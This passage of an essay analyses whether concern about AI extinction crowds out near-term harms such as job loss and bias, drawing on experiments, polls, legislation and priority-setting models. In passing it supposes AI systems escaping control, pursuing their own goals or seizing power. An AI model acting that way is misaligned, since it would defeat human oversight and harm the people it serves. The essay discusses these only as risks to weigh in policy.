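| Capability of causing immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
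| Capability of causing immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *P* is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

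As one would expect, the headlines raised fears of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven effects on those ratings were positive, and the only statistically significant one was an increase. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, which used the same scale. The published figures for the third study imply a 95% interval of very roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the effect on impact ratings, which rules out a large distraction effect but not a small one.

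Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two as about equal. Emma Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

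This is the best available evidence on individual concern. But it covers only what people think a few minutes after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The rating scales also let people rate every risk highly, so someone could rate discrimination as highly as before and still sign a petition about extinction instead. (The first two studies included a ranking and a petition, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings.) The experiments also did not examine which bills a committee takes up or which grants a foundation makes. In a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that the evidence weighs against distraction in individuals, while the question remains open for institutional agendas and funding.

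Hoes and Gilardi also tested existential risk, which most readers take to mean machines that escape control or wipe people out. A headline about a company gaining control of a government might have a different effect, but nobody has tested that with comparable care. Such a headline could make readers take job losses more seriously, or persuade them that lost wages are a minor part of the problem.

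### Five signs from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues base part of their case on a late-2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance. Grunewald looked for displacement in five places and considered the evidence from each weak on its own.

The evidence from policy in 2023 is mixed. Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the height of the alarm about extinction, gave substantial attention to current harms, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. But at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That may be a fair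 division of labour, but the summit is the clearest case from 2023 in which existential risk took up most of a limited agenda.

Grunewald also examined Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, he estimated that searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, while searches about copyright fell by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates assume that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, but a lawsuit or a new AI product could easily have done so.

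Critics of existential-risk talk, such as Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of coverage than before it. A prominent argument evidently brings attention to both sides, although people who followed these critics because of the debate about extinction may not be interested in near-term issues such as hiring software.

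Grants to groups working on current harms did not fall either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, about four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Since foundations take months to decide, these grants show little more than that funding did not collapse immediately.

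The fifth comparison was with environmental politics, where people rarely say that climate change distracts from overfishing. Grunewald doubted that this proved much. Most people who worry about the climate care about both present and future effects, whereas many people in the AI debate care about only one. The parallel is also not wholly reassuring because, as *Ascendant Public Opinion* showed, climate change took a growing share of environmental news.

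In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tracked worldwide Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at the time of the May 2023 statement but stayed very low throughout, and the summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they jumped after reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The search data show little sign that extinction held the public's attention in those years.

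The funding gap remains large. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a gift of over $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, several hundred times the Ford grant, as a sign of how much interest existential risk attracts. But the gift came as cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and there is no reason to think he would otherwise have given it to groups that investigate discrimination. The gap shows that one cause has more money than the other. Showing displacement would require evidence of donors who moved their money from near-term work to existential risk, or who would have supported near-term work if nobody had talked about extinction.

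### Why Narayanan changed his mind

Narayanan used to think that concern about extinction distracted from near-term harms. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) questioned the focus on extinction and argued that the greatest risks from a technology come from the people who control it. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons.

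He distinguished two versions of the worry. The first, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, is that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. The second is that the coalition campaigning on long-run safety takes influence over policy away from the coalition campaigning on ethics. He thought events had not supported the second version either. Since Biden's 2023 order, he had often seen each coalition benefit from the other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

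His judgement carries some weight, since he gave up a position he had defended in public. But it rests on a few cases, most of them from a period when the White House was willing to regulate AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended its provisions on both civil rights and dangerous models. By then, each coalition probably had more to fear from opponents of any regulation than from the other coalition.

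### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Britain offers the most plausible example of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also kept an interest in long-run risks. Loi and colleagues note that it helps to fund the Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping future AI systems under control.

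Bias lost its place in the institute's work, but the problems that ministers named instead were mostly near-term too, since criminals already use AI to commit fraud and produce images of abuse. The government also presented the change as a way to promote economic growth, and announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. National security and good relations with industry seem to have mattered more than fear of extinction. The House of Lords had warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

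Between late September and early November 2025, the Republican US senator Josh Hawley joined Democrats in introducing one bill on long-run AI risk and two on near-term harms. The first would make developers of advanced AI submit it for federal evaluation of risks that include loss of control. The other two would ban AI companions for children and require companies to report layoffs caused by AI. The two kinds of bill need not compete much at this stage, because introducing a bill takes little effort. The serious competition comes later, when congressional leaders decide which bills reach a vote.

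California is more informative, because a governor's signature comes at the end of the process. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. He vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He said it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools, and he had made a similar complaint in 2024, when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed bills on deepfakes. A supporter of the distraction argument could point out that in 2025 the catastrophic-risk bill became law and the workers' bill did not, but both vetoes look more like caution about costs to business than a choice between present and future harms.

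State governments elsewhere have paid little attention to AI takeover. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the risks discussed in reports by state AI committees with those discussed in research on human-computer interaction. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers. AI pursuing its own goals, or goals that conflict with human values, appeared in 48% of the papers but none of the reports, so time spent on rogue AI did not keep these committees from doing more about near-term harms.

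The same comparison is less reassuring about the dangers of success, because the committees also gave little sustained attention to the cultural devaluation of human effort, one way gradual disempowerment might begin. A count of mentions is only a rough guide to priorities, but it suggests that slow, structural dangers can go unnoticed even where nobody is preoccupied with extinction.

### Which AI risks people put first

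People's answers depend heavily on whether a poll question lets them report several worries at once. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. These results alone do not establish that extinction had become the public's main concern about AI.

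Results differ when questions force a choice. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and they chose humans by 52% to 33%. Of all the polls' questions, this comes closest to comparing the dangers of success with takeover risk, although humans using AI to do harm could mean a dictator, a fraudster or a terrorist.

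Trippenbach and colleagues used forced choices more systematically. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, and weighted the results by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

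Of the six themes tested, jobs scored highest, with children close behind. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth. Inequality, the theme closest to the dangers of success, also did poorly, except among people aged 25 to 34. The test did not include a theme on concentrated power, so it does not directly measure how well that danger would do.

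Like polls that ask for the single most important problem, this method shows what people put first, but not whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another. The Seismic Foundation earlier surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, asking about each concern separately, and found that 57% were worried about AI's effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls are worried about losing control of AI. The two concerns are therefore about equally common when people can report both, despite the wide gap when they must choose one.

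Answers about jobs also vary with the question, and many more people see job loss as a national problem than expect to suffer it themselves. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports on an August 2026 survey in which the main fear was again that AI would replace workers. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers told Gallup they worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

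Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them, by a margin that depended on the wording. When the research centre Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% were more excited than concerned about AI. People with almost any ranking of particular risks could share this general unease, so campaigners on either side can find a poll to cite.

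### Do near-term concerns displace long-run ones?

Researchers have paid much less attention to the reverse possibility, that concern about near-term harms distracts from existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read only about immediate dangers, but their published tests of distraction examine only whether existential risk draws concern away from present harms. Those results don't settle the reverse question, because the two effects could differ. People who already know a lot about job loss might keep worrying about it whatever they read, while a new and abstract fear of AI takeover could fade as soon as something more familiar came up.

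Politicians have used near-term problems as a reason to resist long-run measures. Newsom objected that the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. He also feared that it would hold back California's AI companies, so the near-term argument may have contributed little to his opposition. State committees' silence about rogue AI is equally hard to interpret. Members who think an AI takeover is science fiction would have left it out of their reports even if they had no other AI problem to discuss.

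The search data weakly suggest the opposite. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in August 2025, when searches about AI and suicide rose much more, and Trippenbach and colleagues regard the smaller rise as a by-product of the suicide story. A tragedy involving a present-day product seems to have made a few more people curious about the largest risks.

Campaigners could nonetheless deliberately shift attention from long-run risk to near-term harms. Trippenbach and colleagues advise groups concerned about catastrophic risk to begin with jobs, children and relationships, and hope that the resulting laws will also help with larger dangers. They admit that such campaigns may stop at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving governments any new ability to supervise AI. Groups that followed the advice would spend less time talking about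 long-run risk, and if the laws went no further than age limits, they would have achieved little in exchange.

The dangers of AI success are probably more likely to lose attention than extinction is. Well-funded organisations work on extinction risk, and people recognise the term. Power concentration and gradual disempowerment are easily treated as part of complaints about large technology companies or anxiety about jobs. A government could respond to both with a competition case and a retraining scheme while leaving officials free to use obedient AI against their opponents.

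## How can long-run dangers and near-term harms be compared?

The fourth premise of the ranking argument is that people can compare the dangers of success with near-term harms well enough to say which deserves more attention. The size of a problem is a poor guide to where the next dollar or hour should go, because a huge problem may already have plenty of people working on it, or nobody may be able to do much about it.

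### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who want their money or career to do as much good as possible often score problems on three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by an organisation that gives careers advice, defines them roughly as follows:

- *scale*: how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem;
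- *neglectedness*: how little money and labour already goes into solving it;
- *tractability*: what share of the problem people would solve if they doubled the effort.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University, explained in a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, that suitably defined versions of these factors multiply to give the value of a little extra effort. An essay by Cotton-Barratt on research funding reaches nearly the same result from a different starting point:

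*m* = *kB* / *z*.

Here *m* is the value of one more unit of effort, *B* is the benefit of solving the whole problem, and *z* is the effort people have already put in. The constant *k* is the problem's tractability, meaning the percentage of it that a 1% increase in effort solves.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ending labour disruption would be worth 1,000 and preventing officials from seizing power with AI would be worth 300. If *k* is 0.1 for labour disruption and 5,000 units of effort have gone into it, one more unit is worth 0.1 × 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02. If *k* is 0.05 for seizures of power and 50 units have gone into preventing them, one more unit is worth 0.05 × 300 ÷ 50 = 0.3. The next unit would therefore do 15 times as much good if spent on preventing seizures of power, even though that problem is smaller and harder. This advantage disappears once effort on it reaches 750 units,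 when another unit is also worth 0.02.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes this marginal priority from absolute priority, which concerns how much society should spend on a problem in total. In the example, labour disruption would ideally get about 87% of all effort, because *kB* is 100 for labour disruption and 15 for seizures of power. Someone could therefore say that labour disruption deserves far more resources in total and also that the next donation should go elsewhere. Arguments about AI priorities often go wrong because one side is talking about total spending and the other about the next unit of spending.

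The method is easy to manipulate by defining one problem more narrowly than another. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem usually scores better than a broad one, so "combating malaria" scores better than "global health". A campaigner could exploit this by comparing AI-enabled military coups, on which very few people work, with labour disruption as a whole. It would be fairer to compare the coups with something equally narrow, such as trials of wage insurance.

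*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that a problem may also be neglected because other funders know it is less important or harder than it looks. *Against neglectedness* objects that work on some problems brings little benefit until they are almost completely solved, and gives the example of eliminating an infectious disease. Preventing a coup may be similar, because if nine of a country's ten security agencies adopt strict controls on obedient AI, the tenth might still be able to seize power. Wage insurance, by contrast, helps each displaced worker it reaches, even if it reaches only half of them.

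### Surviving and flourishing

The three factors can also be used to compare long-run dangers with one another. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell do this in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which derives the model *V* = *S* × *F*. They divide the value of an action into its effects up to 2100 and its effects afterwards, and set aside the earlier effects because they assume that nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future. The later value is the chance that humanity survives (*S*) times how well it flourishes if it does (*F*). They count humanity as failing to survive if something happens this century that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. They measure *F* against the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

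With MacAskill's figures of *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, completely solving flourishing gains 36 times as much as completely solving survival. The ratio is the same for a 1% reduction in each problem, and in general it is

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*).

This is the odds of surviving (4 to 1) divided by the odds that correspond to *F* (1 to 9), which gives 36. Raising *F* from 0.1 to only 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

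The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. MacAskill and Trammell use the figures in the first four rows. The last row adds someone who is pessimistic about survival but thinks any future in which humanity survives would be fairly good.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
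| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

A high chance of catastrophe therefore reverses the order, and Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* accepts that the argument fails for anyone who thinks the chance is high. It cites a survey in which expert forecasters put the risk of extinction this century at 1%, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risks. The estimates of *F* are much less certain because they depend on the argument that very good futures are a narrow target.

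The dangers of success thus compete for attention with takeover risk as well as with near-term harms. Classic takeover scenarios lower *S*. A dictatorship or a slow loss of human influence may leave a future of some value, in which case it lowers *F*. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which raising *S* lowers *F*. Governments could form a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and would reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the world government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it, so somebody who considered only survival would choose the worse option.

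However, the boundary between *S* and *F* is unintuitive, as MacAskill and Trammell admit. A coup that destroys almost all future value counts against *S*, while a slightly milder one counts against *F*. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post arguing that existential risk isn't everything, objected that most bad forms of lock-in would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. If so, the disagreement is partly about labels, and preventing a permanent dictatorship is important whichever label is used.

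Another argument for flourishing is that survival work may mostly save worlds with poor futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%. But 95% of preventable catastrophes occur in the badly run world, so the expected *F* in a rescued world is only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what it would be if *F* in the rescued world were 10%. The example assumes a strong link between recklessness and a poor future. Technical bad luck, such as alignment turning out to be very difficult, could threaten a well-run world too, and rescuing that world would be worth much more.

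### Where low tractability reverses the order

MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. A company can pay for alignment research alone, and a country can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, but rules about digital minds or resources in space usually need many governments to agree. People also strongly want to stay alive, so evidence of danger may lead to large budgets, whereas few voters will demand that society avoid a subtle moral mistake a thousand years from now. Some useful work is possible early. Asteroid mining already raises questions of ownership, and the answers might set precedents for property in deep space. AI safety also looked hopelessly speculative until researchers built the field.

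They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. They put its scale at around 100 times that of survival. They conclude only that flourishing is at least roughly comparable in priority, although these figures, taken literally, give it a large advantage. The caution is sensible, because the least favourable figures in their ranges reverse the order. If flourishing has 1.9 times the scale of survival, 10 times the neglectedness and a hundredth of the tractability, an extra unit of effort on it would do about a fifth as much good as one on survival (1.9 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.19).

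Averages over such a broad category are also a poor guide to particular dangers. Preventing an AI-enabled coup is unusual among flourishing problems because many people already fear dictatorship and a single government can tighten control of its own army, so it is probably much more tractable than resolving the ethics of space.

None of this ranks anything against job losses, because MacAskill and Trammell removed effects before 2100 in their first step. In their model a lost job counts only if it changes *S* or *F*. To put near-term harms back, let *N* be the value of effects this century and *L* the value of the best feasible future in the same units, so that the total is

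*N* + *L* × *S* × *F*.

Suppose a grant could either prevent one unit of near-term harm or raise *F* from 0.1 to 0.101. With *S* at 0.8, the second use is worth 0.8 × 0.001 × *L* = 0.0008*L*, so it is better only if *L* exceeds 1,250. Most longtermists would put *L* far higher. Someone who doubts that people today owe much to possible future people could put it lower, and no forecast about AI would show who was right.

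### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Governments and foundations rarely give everything to one problem. Another invented example shows when dividing effort makes sense. An organisation has 100 units of effort and gives *x* to near-term harms and *y* to long-run dangers. It wants to maximise

*U* = ln *x* + 3 ln(*y* + *sx*).

The logarithms mean each doubling of effort on a problem adds the same amount of value, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The 3 means a doubling is worth three times as much on long-run dangers as on near-term harms. The spillover *s* measures how much near-term work also helps with long-run dangers. At *s* = 0.5, two units of near-term work help the long run as much as one unit of direct work. A negative *s* means near-term work makes the long-run problem worse.

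Since *x* and *y* add up to 100, *y* is 100 − *x*, and the organisation can rewrite its goal as

*U* = ln *x* + 3 ln(100 − (1 − *s*)*x*).

At the maximum, moving a little effort in either direction gains nothing, so the derivative is zero:

1/*x* = 3(1 − *s*) / (100 − (1 − *s*)*x*).

Cross-multiplying gives 100 = 4(1 − *s*)*x*, and therefore

*x* = 25 / (1 − *s*).

| Spillover *s* | Near-term effort *x* | Long-run effort *y* | Effective long-run effort *y* + *sx* |
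|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 75 |
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

The formula holds only while *x* and *y* are both positive, which requires *s* to be below 0.75. If *s* is 0.75 or higher, the organisation should put all 100 units into near-term work, because that work then also contributes so much to the long run.

Effective long-run effort is 75 in every row. With a spillover of 0.5, the organisation can double its near-term work without weakening its protection against long-run dangers. Of two people with the same values, one may therefore recommend 17 units for near-term harms and the other 50 because they disagree about spillover, which is a factual question.

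If every unit did as much good as the one before (constant returns) and there were no spillover, the organisation would instead maximise *x* + 3*y*. Each unit would be worth 1 on near-term harms and 3 on long-run dangers, so all 100 would go to long-run dangers. The same would happen if the weight were 1.01 instead of 3. Much of the fear that longtermism must take all resources from other causes comes from assuming nearly constant returns.

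There is some evidence for diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, because people tend to solve the easiest and most valuable ones first. The United States, for instance, approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research resources grew exponentially. But he expects higher returns in very new fields, which is a reason to put more into a subject like AI-enabled coups than the law implies.

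The logarithm also guarantees that the best split includes some near-term work, because ln *x* falls without limit as *x* approaches zero. In reality, other people already do some of this work. If they supply *e* units of near-term effort and there is no spillover, the organisation's own best contribution falls to *x* = 25 − 0.75*e*, reaching zero when *e* is about 33. A small foundation may then be right to spend everything on long-run dangers, while a government responsible for the whole budget would be right to split it.

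### What can wait

Comparing problems by size alone leaves out how much is lost by postponing work on each. Suppose one problem does 10 units of harm a year and people could fix it just as well in two years. Waiting would then add 20 units of harm. Another problem has a 5% chance each year of causing a permanent loss of 1,000 units, so a two-year delay adds an expected loss of about 97.5 units. But if the second danger cannot arise for ten years and preparing for it takes only two, a two-year delay now adds no expected loss, and the first problem should come first.

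Near-term harms vary in urgency too. Money can make up for lost wages later, but not for missed experience or missed medical treatment.

Long-run dangers are most urgent when a choice is about to become permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. For example, the founders of a constitution could use advanced AI to lock it in. They would train a system to enforce the constitution, make every military and police machine obey that system, and store copies of the system in several places. They could then reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals.

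*Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one, so lock-in need not be permanent from the start. For example, leaders whose power was secure for ten years could use that time to develop the technology to keep it secure for fifty. If lock-in can grow this way, safeguards are most valuable before the first period begins.

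Some of these safeguards only postpone a decision, so they leave most of the budget free for other work and do not require anyone to know what the best future looks like. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests making major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning claims to resources beyond Earth. A legislature could also make emergency powers to use AI in policing lapse unless it renews them.

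Priorities also depend on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that work to prevent AI takeover does the most good if that point is roughly two to ten years away, and that people who can start immediately have the most influence at the early end of that range. Work on improving the future probably does the most good if that point is more than ten years away, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover that would undo the improvements, and research on unfamiliar problems has time to mature.

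Two Forethought researchers also estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided takeover. Both rated the 2035 scenario highest, 30–50% above the 2027 one and 55–90% above the 2045 one. A funder would therefore need to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one for the effort to be worth as much. The researchers called several inputs guesses and said they could easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Even so, deciding when to act on takeover requires judging how good the future would be if it were avoided.

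Work on power concentration differs from the rest of the work on improving the future. One of the researchers estimated that if the United States dominated advanced AI, the chance of a coup there would be about 22% in the 2027 scenario, 10% in the 2035 one and 7% in the 2045 one. The chance falls partly because slower progress gives institutions more time to adapt. Controls on military AI are therefore more urgent if advanced AI is close, while research on the ethics of space is less urgent. Labour policy would change too, because a three-year course is a waste if AI will be doing the job in two years, and a system for replacing lost income is needed sooner.

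Comparisons should cover several possible arrival dates for AI, weighting the value of each kind of work in each scenario by that scenario's probability. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes later, and thinks work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for safeguards against coups, which a country would want in any decade, but less so for a crash programme that burns out its staff.

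### Can anyone predict effects so far ahead?

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions people make today. They begin with how much time humanity may have left. If it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, it would have over 200,000 more years, and the Earth may remain habitable for up to a billion years.

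One objection is that nobody can know what those effects will be. A legislator who delays a vote by an hour changes when hundreds of people get home, and perhaps which children they have. There is no reason to expect these unknown consequences to be better rather than worse, so they cancel out in a comparison of expected values. The objection is much harder to answer when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. For example, giving democracies powerful AI might protect them from foreign dictators but also help a future president become a dictator. Philosophers call this problem complex cluelessness, and stating an estimate more precisely does not resolve it.

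A related worry is that the effects of present actions will fade, as most of history's quarrels have left little trace after a few centuries. MacAskill replies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, since a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably before it settles. The death of rulers, one source of upheaval, would matter less if AI kept pursuing their aims.

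He also thinks the worry applies to extinction and takeover. If humans died out, another species would, in his view, more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth eventually, and there is a roughly even chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if nothing from Earth did. An AI that seized power would probably build a civilisation too. So anyone who thinks preventing takeover is good for the long run must judge that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one, and can hardly refuse on principle to compare a democratic future with a dictatorial one.

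This reply shows that lasting effects are possible and that we can sometimes tell good ones from bad, but it does not show that most policies have them. Thorstad (2021) argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the best option for the far future is the best option overall in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. A choice between two retraining schemes probably has no long-run effect that anyone could estimate, so officials should judge the schemes by how much they help workers. The long-run argument is stronger for a few decisions whose effects could clearly become permanent, such as who commands a fully automated army.

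### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value can also favour acting on tiny chances, as in Loi and colleagues' example of a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why this is hard to avoid. Suppose someone can repeatedly swap a prize for one a million times better, but each swap multiplies the chance of winning by 0.999. Every swap looks sensible, yet after 10,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 22,000. Stopping at any point means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a trivial extra risk.

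One response is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point a larger future is hardly better. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that this would limit what anyone should give up for a tiny chance of a very large future. But it may weaken MacAskill's other argument. If the limit is low, a free and contented society may already be close to it, *F* would be high, and survival could become the larger problem again.

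The dangers of success depend less on tiny probabilities than the objection suggests. In the Forethought estimates, the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources within about a century is between 13% and 25%, depending on the researcher and on when AI arrives. These are rough guesses, but few people would ignore a 13% risk of losing their house. The chance that one small donation changes the outcome may still be tiny, like the chance that one vote decides a national election. A government that decides what an army buys has a much larger chance of changing the outcome, so it has less reason to worry about the paradox.

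### What people alive today are owed

Even if nearly all the value lies in the far future, it doesn't follow that people must always act for its sake. In *Summary*, a guide to Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley separates an axiological claim, about which actions have the best consequences, from a deontic claim, about what people ought to do. A parent may feed their own child even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Similarly, a government has duties to the citizens who pay its taxes and obey its laws.

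Greaves and MacAskill answer that such considerations give way when the stakes are high enough, provided that the best option does not violate anyone's rights or demand an enormous sacrifice. This argument is persuasive for a donor choosing between two charities, but weaker for a state that would have to break a promise, such as a promise to pay unemployment benefits that workers have already paid for, because breaking it would wrong those workers as well as leave them worse off.

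The essay *Against Longtermism* argues that strong longtermism requires people to ignore the consequences of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. That would be a serious fault in a guide for governments. MacAskill's claims in the *Better Futures* essays, published by Forethought, are more modest. He writes that special obligations to people now alive are among the moral reasons to weigh, and that these obligations generally favour work on survival.

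Long-run dangers also threaten people who are alive today. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion, without counting future generations. This calculation supports action against extinction and takeover, but there is no accepted dollar value for losing political power while remaining safe and well fed. Still, anyone under 40 could spend most of their life under a dictator who came to power in the 2030s, which gives them reason to object without considering the distant future.

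### Fairness to those already harmed

A worker whose employer replaced them, or a patient whom a biased program overlooked, can make a different kind of claim, that someone has harmed them and owes them a remedy. If the employer saved money by replacing the worker, the worker lost a job so that other people could gain. A possible greater benefit to future generations doesn't cancel the obligation to remedy the harm, just as a thief who gives stolen money to a better cause still owes it to the victim.

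A longtermist can accept this and set aside a minimum for redress before dividing the rest of the budget. Such a minimum may take very little away from long-run work. In the allocation example with *s* = −0.5, the best division gives 16.7 units to near-term harms. Requiring at least 20 lowers *U* by about 0.025, the same loss as an 0.8% cut in effective long-run effort. With diminishing returns, a small move away from the best division barely changes *U*.

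Redress also doesn't have to come from the same budget. A court can make a hospital or software company pay for the harm it caused, with money that probably would never have gone to research on power concentration. The conflict is greater for prevention and public support, where no wrongdoer can pay. Fairness then gives extra weight to people already badly off, but it doesn't by itself determine how much, and people living under a future dictatorship would be badly off too.

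### Who may set the priorities?

Even a correct comparison might be the wrong basis for a decision. If a few philosophers and donors used estimates of *F* to decide what a country's legislature should work on, they would be exercising the kind of unchecked influence that makes power concentration dangerous. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) leaves open whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process. A voter who thinks it must would object to being left out of the decision even if the outcome were good.

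Private donors may use such estimates to decide how to spend their own money, but a legislator needs reasons that constituents could understand and reject. Many constituents would probably put jobs first, as many people did when the Seismic Foundation made them choose. The legislator can still argue that these constituents are mistaken about the risks, publish the forecasts, and ask for their support at the next election.

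But a present-day majority has limited authority too, because the people who would live longest with a permanent decision cannot vote on it, and some have not been born. Constitutions also bind later generations, and most democracies deal with this by allowing amendments. Keeping decisions about AI open to change in the same way would let voters spend more on displaced workers this year, but would deny any government the right to make its control of advanced AI permanent.

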